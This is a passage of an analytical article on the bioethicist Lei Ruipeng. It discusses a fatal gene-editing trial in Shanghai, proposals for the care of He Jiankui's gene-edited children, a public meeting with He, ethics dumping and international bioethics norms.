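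The dates come from the city investigators' findings, which CCTV News published as *上海公布“交大医学院基因编辑研究事件”调查结果* (2026), and from a commentary by Qi Zhi on the science news site ScienceNet, *6岁女童死于基因治疗* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 January 2025 | The ethics committee of Xinhua Hospital approves the trial |
| 17 February 2025 | A toxicity report describes liver damage in all four treated monkeys and kidney damage in one |
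| 20 February 2025 | The family signs the consent form |
| 24 March 2025 | The girl receives the injection |
| 31 March 2025 | She dies |
| 2 April 2025 | The committee attributes the death to the treatment and demands an end to the trial |

The investigators found that the committee noticed in January that safety data were missing, asked for them, and then approved the trial without them. Qiu Zilong's team did not pass the monkey report to the head of the clinical study, although one team member, Yang, also worked at the hospital. The consent form listed serious complications but did not make the risk of death prominent enough.

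The public learned of the death only on 23 July 2026, from an investigation by *Science* and the website Retraction Watch. Qiu Zilong's team had published its animal research in *Nature* that February without mentioning the girl. The city investigators found no fabricated data in the paper but criticised the omission. Qiu Zilong and Yang lost their jobs, and the head of the ethics committee's office lost that post.

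In an August interview with Caixin, *对话｜邱仁宗* (2026), Qiu Renzong said that the researchers had not put the girl's safety first and that the committee had become a rubber stamp. The official findings came three months later and largely support him. The committee did ask the right question, but nobody enforced its request, so the girl was no better protected than if it had asked nothing.

He went further when he spoke to the journalist Shi Jingjing (2026) for *基因编辑，一个6岁女孩之死*. He said that a committee must never approve a trial that carries a risk of death, and that only patients who would otherwise die should receive experimental treatment with such a risk. This seems too strict as a general rule, since many trials carry some small risk of death. But his conclusion about this trial is hard to dispute, because the girl could have lived for decades without the treatment and nobody had shown that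 it would help her.

Lei is not known to have commented publicly on the case, so these criticisms are Qiu's alone. But the case bears on her proposals. The hospital already had a rule to follow, because the 2023 medical review rules were in force and, as Qi points out, they require a reasonable balance of risk and benefit. A provincial or national committee would have had less reason to please a well-known scientist and might have insisted on the monkey data. But it would have needed the power to withhold approval until the data arrived, because it could have made the same mistake if it had relied on the same incomplete file.

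The case also shows that a public register can warn other families only if someone makes researchers keep it up to date. According to Shi, the trial had an entry on an online register of clinical trials, but the researchers did not add the girl's death until 30 July 2026, a week after the press had reported it.

Money was also a problem, as Zhang and Lei had feared, though in a form they had not discussed. The girl's family gave 5.34 million yuan (roughly $790,000) towards the research, mostly for making the viruses and testing them on animals. They also gave members of the team money and gifts worth about 1.06 million yuan, most of it to Yang. Qiu Renzong objected that participants already bear the risk of a trial and should not have to pay for it. China's Civil Code forbids researchers to charge them. The family's payments also gave the team a reason to go ahead when the results in monkeys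 warranted a delay.

Jane Qiu's *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* (2026) describes a similar failure in another gene-editing trial, led by the Shanghai company HuidaGene, where a death stayed undisclosed for about 15 months. Several researchers told her that Chinese hospitals commonly fail to disclose such events.

Until recently, only the hospital itself reviewed a high-risk trial of this kind, according to the medical news outlet Yixuejie in *首例脑部基因编辑试验与一名6岁女孩之死* (2026). A regulation in force since 1 May 2026 requires national filing for high-risk biomedical techniques and sets rules for research funds. Yixuejie calls the filing *bei'an*, the term Zhang and Lei used for recording without review. The filing will therefore meet their objection only if officials examine the safety data before the first patient is treated.

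## Disagreements over the gene-edited children, open debate and international norms

In early 2022, while He Jiankui was still in prison, Lei and Qiu Renzong sent the National Health Commission and the ministries of science and education a plan for looking after the three girls born from his experiment.

### The case for special protection

According to the South China Morning Post's *Scientists call for China to protect world’s first gene-edited babies*, Lei and Qiu wanted the government to fund a "research and care organisation" for the children. Doctors would regularly check their whole genomes for abnormalities and treat any disease related to the editing. He Jiankui would bear the main responsibility for their health, and their parents, his former university and the government would share it. Progress Educational Trust's *Jailed scientist Dr He Jiankui should be made responsible for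 children* adds that the sequencing would continue for life and that He's responsibility would be financial and legal as well as moral.

The plan was based partly on the health risks, which Lei called "unknown unknowns". She thought the editing could have done severe damage that would be hard to detect or measure with current technology. If so, a doctor who waited for symptoms might lose the chance to treat a disease early.

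Lei and Qiu also considered the three girls a new vulnerable group, unable to protect their own interests. All small children are vulnerable in this way, but these girls had unusual problems. Ryan Ferrell, a former consultant to He Jiankui, said the stigma of HIV gave their families reason to fear even simple visits to a doctor. He Jiankui had offered the children insurance for their first 18 years, but according to the anthropologist Eben Kirksey, insurers would not issue the policies because the babies were premature.

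The last reason was a duty to future generations. The girls may pass the changes to their children, and other scientists may produce more edited people. In the South China Morning Post's *‘We should be prepared’*, Qiu said that some countries might allow heritable editing and that anyone with the technology could do it illegally. He wanted a policy in place before that happened.

The case for paying for the girls' care is strong and doesn't depend on any claim about future generations. He Jiankui exposed them to the risk, and the insurance he offered fell through. Most of the criticism was about the monitoring and the research centre.

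### Objections at the Kent roundtable

On 18 March 2022, Joy Zhang chaired an online roundtable on the proposal, and Lei was one of the ten panellists. The Centre for Global Science and Epistemic Justice published a summary of each panellist's remarks.

Sarah Chan, a bioethicist at the University of Edinburgh, commended the Chinese bioethicists for taking up the problem but thought their plan could lead to the discrimination they wanted to prevent. She noted that children conceived naturally also have mutations but aren't put under surveillance, and asked what justified watching edited people's reproduction more closely and who would benefit. She also distrusted the appeal to future generations, because concern for hypothetical people could harm the three children.

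Benjamin Hurlbut of Arizona State University, who studies the politics of biomedical research, objected to experts giving themselves a role in the girls' lives. He argued that the children had already served to demonstrate a technique and might now serve to demonstrate bioethicists' responsibility. In his view, outsiders could share responsibility for the children only if invited by the families.

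Hurlbut's condition is a good default, but families who fear exposure may not ask for help even when a child needs it. Offering care that the families are free to refuse would address most of his concern. It is also close to what Ferrell said the families wanted, a compassionate healthcare team independent of the people involved in the experiment.

Robin Lovell-Badge, a stem cell biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, disliked Lei and Qiu's phrase "genetic mayhem". He pointed out that some people, including some in China, are born with CCR5 mutations, so the girls might not differ much from other people. He accepted careful and subtle monitoring but wanted them to live like other children. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the twins did not have the well-known natural deletion and the procedure had apparently also changed other parts of their DNA. Lovell-Badge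 complained that nobody had publicly verified He Jiankui's original data, which made a proper medical assessment difficult.

Lei replied that the draft was a first attempt to start a conversation. She agreed with Chan that bioethicists must balance the needs of present and future people, but maintained that the uncertainty of germline editing called for extra precaution. She said special protection was meant to give the girls a fair chance of a good life, not to deny that they were equals. She wanted the families' and children's views to be given due weight, and agreed with Lovell-Badge that any assessment of their needs required more openness.

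### When monitoring protects a child

Lei also gave the roundtable a list of open questions, including what morally distinguishes protection from restriction and how to observe that distinction in practice. This distinction is the main issue in the dispute, since even some of her critics accepted a little monitoring.

The physical burden of testing is probably not the main problem. Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, noted that families can do some genetic tests at home with a saliva kit. Jay Johnson, an American with HIV, took part in an early trial that disabled CCR5 in some of his blood cells, and he described his ten years of follow-up appointments as "very short and sweet". Unlike the gene-edited children, however, Johnson chose to take part, as an adult.

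Whether doctors could act on the results matters more. Ayo Wahlberg, an anthropologist at the University of Copenhagen, distinguished mutations that doctors can act on from variants whose significance nobody knows. If a test found a harmful change in TP53, a gene whose mutations raise the risk of many cancers, doctors could check the girl for tumours early. A change that nobody could interpret would lead to no treatment, but she might grow up with a label and a good deal of worry. Lei's "unknown unknowns" would produce many such results.

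Monitoring therefore seems to protect a child when the results could change her care, her family can refuse it, and her doctors keep the data confidential. It restricts her when she is required to take part for the sake of science or her descendants. By this standard, Lei and Qiu could defend offering the parents one thorough genome test, with further tests only if the first found something treatable, but compulsory lifelong sequencing would be much harder to justify.

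The Canadian bioethicist Françoise Baylis made a similar suggestion in comments to the South China Morning Post. Instead of a research centre, she wanted clinician-scientists who would focus on the girls' well-being and owe them a doctor's duty of confidentiality. Qiu himself later argued in *The M Case* (2026), an essay on the death in Shanghai, that scientific or social interests should never override those of research participants. That principle would rule out monitoring the three girls mainly to protect the human gene pool.

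At the end of the roundtable, the participants agreed in objecting to treating people differently just because someone had edited their genes. Di Zhang of Peking Union Medical College said that many Chinese bioethicists would agree with Chan and Hurlbut. Zhang thought the well-being of Chinese people with HIV was the bigger issue, since outdated rules still kept couples from the fertility treatment that might have made He Jiankui's offer unnecessary.

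By August 2023 Lei was recommending a less specific plan, proposing with Liao and colleagues that the state convene experts to work out feasible measures. Their model was the Warnock Committee, which Britain set up after the birth of Louise Brown, the first test-tube baby. They credit the British approach with protecting Brown's health and rights. This seems doubtful, because the government set up the committee in 1982, four years after her birth, to advise on fertility treatment and embryo research in general. The committee is a better model for writing national policy than for looking after the three gene-edited children.

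### The public meeting with He Jiankui

After leaving prison, He Jiankui opened a laboratory in Beijing and announced plans for a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. Lei, Joy Zhang and two colleagues based in the United States invited him to speak at an online meeting on 11 February 2023.

He was already recruiting patients and hoped to start a clinical trial by March 2025. Zhang and colleagues explained that Chinese academics avoided discussing him in public because the subject was politically sensitive, and that their silence left him free to promote himself on social media. They worried that he might endanger another group of desperate patients. They expected he might use the meeting for publicity and refuse to answer questions, but thought the public would learn something even from a refusal. They also wanted to hear from ordinary Chinese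 scientists, who often need their institution's permission to speak publicly.

About 110 people from 13 countries attended, roughly 70 of them based in China. The organisers admitted only academic journals and Chinese scholarly media because they feared that international media would deter Chinese participants. They gave He 40 minutes, but he spoke for 25, mostly about basic biology, and spent less than two minutes on his own research. When participants asked which restrictions he was under, how old his patients would be, and whether his new work involved heritable editing, he told them to email their questions.

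Lei, who co-chaired the meeting, recalled that she had first met He in November 2018 at a national bioethics conference in Shanghai, where she chaired a session on possible abuses of genome editing. He announced the twins' birth about a week later.

Another speaker, Xie Shangxian, works mainly with microorganisms but once applied for a grant to study mouse faeces. He did not know that research on animals needed a separate ethics review until his university's research office rejected the application. His mistake supports Lei's case for regular ethics training, since he had no wish to evade the rules.

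Two days after the meeting, He Jiankui announced that he would suspend his social media updates and concentrate on research, according to the South China Morning Post's *He Jiankui, Chinese creator of world’s first gene-edited babies, cancels Oxford event*. Zhang and Lei, in their essay for The Hastings Center, credit the meeting with prompting this announcement and with leading China's mainstream media to challenge his new project for the first time. On 2 March more than 200 Chinese bioethicists, lawyers and scientists met online with patient representatives. The speakers endorsed a statement that condemned his gene therapy research as irresponsible and called for transparent regulation.

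He was soon speaking publicly again, announcing on 21 February that he had a Hong Kong visa and was in touch with universities and companies, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *End of an Error?*. The authorities immediately reviewed his application and revoked the visa because he had made false statements. The organisers' claim that their event had helped minimise the chance of another scandal therefore looks optimistic.

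Critics in the media and academia accused the organisers of rehabilitating He Jiankui's reputation. Kirksey, who had himself invited He to speak at Oxford, called the appearance "a publicity stunt" that showed how little credibility He had. The meeting gave He attention, but he already had plenty, including an interview in the *Guardian* a week earlier. His refusal to answer scientists in front of their colleagues probably did him more harm than good. The organisers could have reduced the risk by giving him his 40 minutes only if he agreed to take questions.

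Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society had a different concern, that the focus on He Jiankui distracted from whether heritable editing has any medical justification. This seems fair, since participants directed most of their questions at him and he answered none.

### Cultural difference and shared rules

Lei's support for open debate extends to international rules. In 2019 Zhai, Lei and a co-author urged Chinese scientists and bioethicists to do more to help standardise regulation across countries. Some people in China justified not taking part by claiming that international ethical guidelines were incompatible with Chinese traditional culture. The three flatly disagreed, arguing that cultural differences did not justify rejecting the guidelines. They pointed out that Chinese scholars had helped to draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, UNESCO's declaration on the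 human genome, and the main international guidelines on medical research.

This record shows that Chinese scholars could accept the rules, but it does not show that the rules are culturally neutral, and supporters of a Confucian bioethics doubt that they are. Fan Ruiping (2011), in *中國生命倫理學前途何在？* (on the future of Chinese bioethics), denied that thirty years of research had given China a bioethics of its own. Fan thought most of this work had imported modern Western values, treated them as universal and applied them locally. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *西方生命伦理学的方法论困境与基于儒家生命伦理学的超越思路* (on moving beyond Western bioethics by way of Confucian thought), argued that a universal ethics founded on individualism is poorly suited to the complexity of moral life.

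BMJ's *Confucian-inspired global bioethics* (2025) gives the example of East Asian societies with a Confucian heritage, where a person's moral standing often depends on relationships. It argues that a field dominated by Western assumptions will struggle to express values that people elsewhere can share.

In a comment beneath Zhang and Lei's 2023 essay, Qiu called the phrase "Chinese bioethics" in its title misleading and asked whether there was also a British bioethics or a Chinese physics. He wrote that only "a handful of people" wanted to rebuild the field on Confucian principles because, in their view, respect for persons, justice and the duties to help and not to harm came from the West.

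The comparison with physics isn't quite fair, because no experiment can settle how much say a family should have in a patient's treatment. But Qiu has a good point about origins, since a principle can be sound wherever people first wrote it down. Zhang and Lei seem to have used the phrase only for the community of bioethicists in China, a use that even Fan considered harmless.

The Hastings Center's *He Jiankui’s Genetic Misadventure, Part 2* finds that Chinese critics opposed He Jiankui's experiment for much the same reasons as Western critics, and that no ethical framework specific to China supports the experiment. A Confucian approach might give the family a larger role in consent, but He had misled the families as well.

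The argument over the three girls did not follow national lines either. Someone who puts relationships first would probably favour leaving decisions to the families, which is what Hurlbut, an American, wanted. Di Zhang told the roundtable that China should contribute a better expression of shared values, not cultural particularity. Lei's position is similar, although she leaves room for local institutions. Her 2023 paper with Liao and Ma recommends learning from Western practice while adapting governance to Chinese conditions.

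### Ethics dumping

That paper is about ethics dumping, which means moving research to a country with weaker oversight because it would not be allowed at home. The term came out of a European Union research programme in 2013. Some researchers do it deliberately, and others because they don't know the local conditions. Liao and colleagues describe four Chinese cases:

- **Golden Rice.** In 2008 a researcher from Tufts University in the United States selected 72 schoolchildren in Hunan for a study of genetically modified rice without valid consent. Each child eventually received 80,000 yuan in compensation.
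- **The Berlin Heart.** In 2004 a Shanghai hospital gave a 12-year-old patient an artificial heart that China had not approved, with the help of a doctor from Germany, and an unproven stem cell treatment. The child died 15 months later.
- **He Jiankui's experiment.** Several American scientists knew about it beforehand, and his former doctoral supervisor, Michael Deem, was present when He explained the trial to couples.
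- **Head transplantation.** The Italian surgeon Sergio Canavero found a partner in Harbin after his university in Turin dismissed him over the plan. China's health authorities stopped the proposed operation on a living patient.

The He case fits the definition least well, because He Jiankui was a Chinese scientist who raised his own money and worked in his own country. If Deem helped to run a trial that he could not have run in Texas, the term may apply to his part in it. Scientists who only knew about the trial failed in another way, by not reporting it.

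Liao and colleagues blame weak awareness of ethics, gaps in regulation, committees that lack expertise or independence, pressure to publish, and a belief among some researchers that looser rules would help China overtake the West. They propose better-organised ethics committees, more research on governance, stronger laws, training and self-regulation by institutions, and support for victims. Research on their proposed high-risk list would need approval from a regional committee and confirmation at national level, partly modelled on Japan's two-step review. They also call for civil remedies so that people harmed by such research can defend their rights in law.

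These measures rely almost entirely on China, which makes sense as advice to Chinese policymakers but leaves out what the researchers' home countries could do. Canavero's case shows why both matter. When his university refused the project, he could still take it elsewhere, and it stopped only when China refused as well. Foreign universities and funders could help by requiring their researchers to follow the stricter of the home and host countries' rules and to report suspicious projects abroad.

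### Work with UNESCO, iGEM and the WHO

Lei has since taken part in writing international norms. In May 2025 she spent five days at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris, where experts discussed draft ethical recommendations on neurotechnology (devices and methods that record or alter brain and nervous system activity). According to UESTC's *Professor Lei Ruipeng Attends UNESCO International Conference on Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2025), the Chinese government appointed her and she proposed revisions. UNESCO's member states adopted the recommendation that November. UESTC does not describe her revisions, so her influence on the final text is unclear.

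Later in 2025 she moderated a session in Paris on governing synthetic biology in the Global South. It was part of a conference on responsibility held alongside iGEM, an international student competition in the field. According to UESTC's *Professor Lei Ruipeng from AI-HSS Moderates Thematic Session* (2025), she was the first Chinese expert to moderate there. Speakers from Australia, Brazil, India and the United States discussed how current arrangements exclude poorer countries and what institutions might give them a fairer role. The session dealt with a weakness in the 2019 argument for shared rules, which said little about who gets to write them.

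Lei's co-author Zhai sat on the World Health Organization committee that developed standards for human genome editing. Lei's own work at the organization was on COVID-19.

Lei wrote about He Jiankui in her own name, but at UNESCO in Paris she spoke as a representative of China. In a 2020 essay for The Hastings Center, she and Qiu criticised the secrecy around He's verdict, and three years later she and Zhang complained that the restrictions on him were still not public. UESTC reports that she voiced China's perspectives at UNESCO. Her revisions there may have matched her own views, but they are weaker evidence of what she thinks than the essays she signed.
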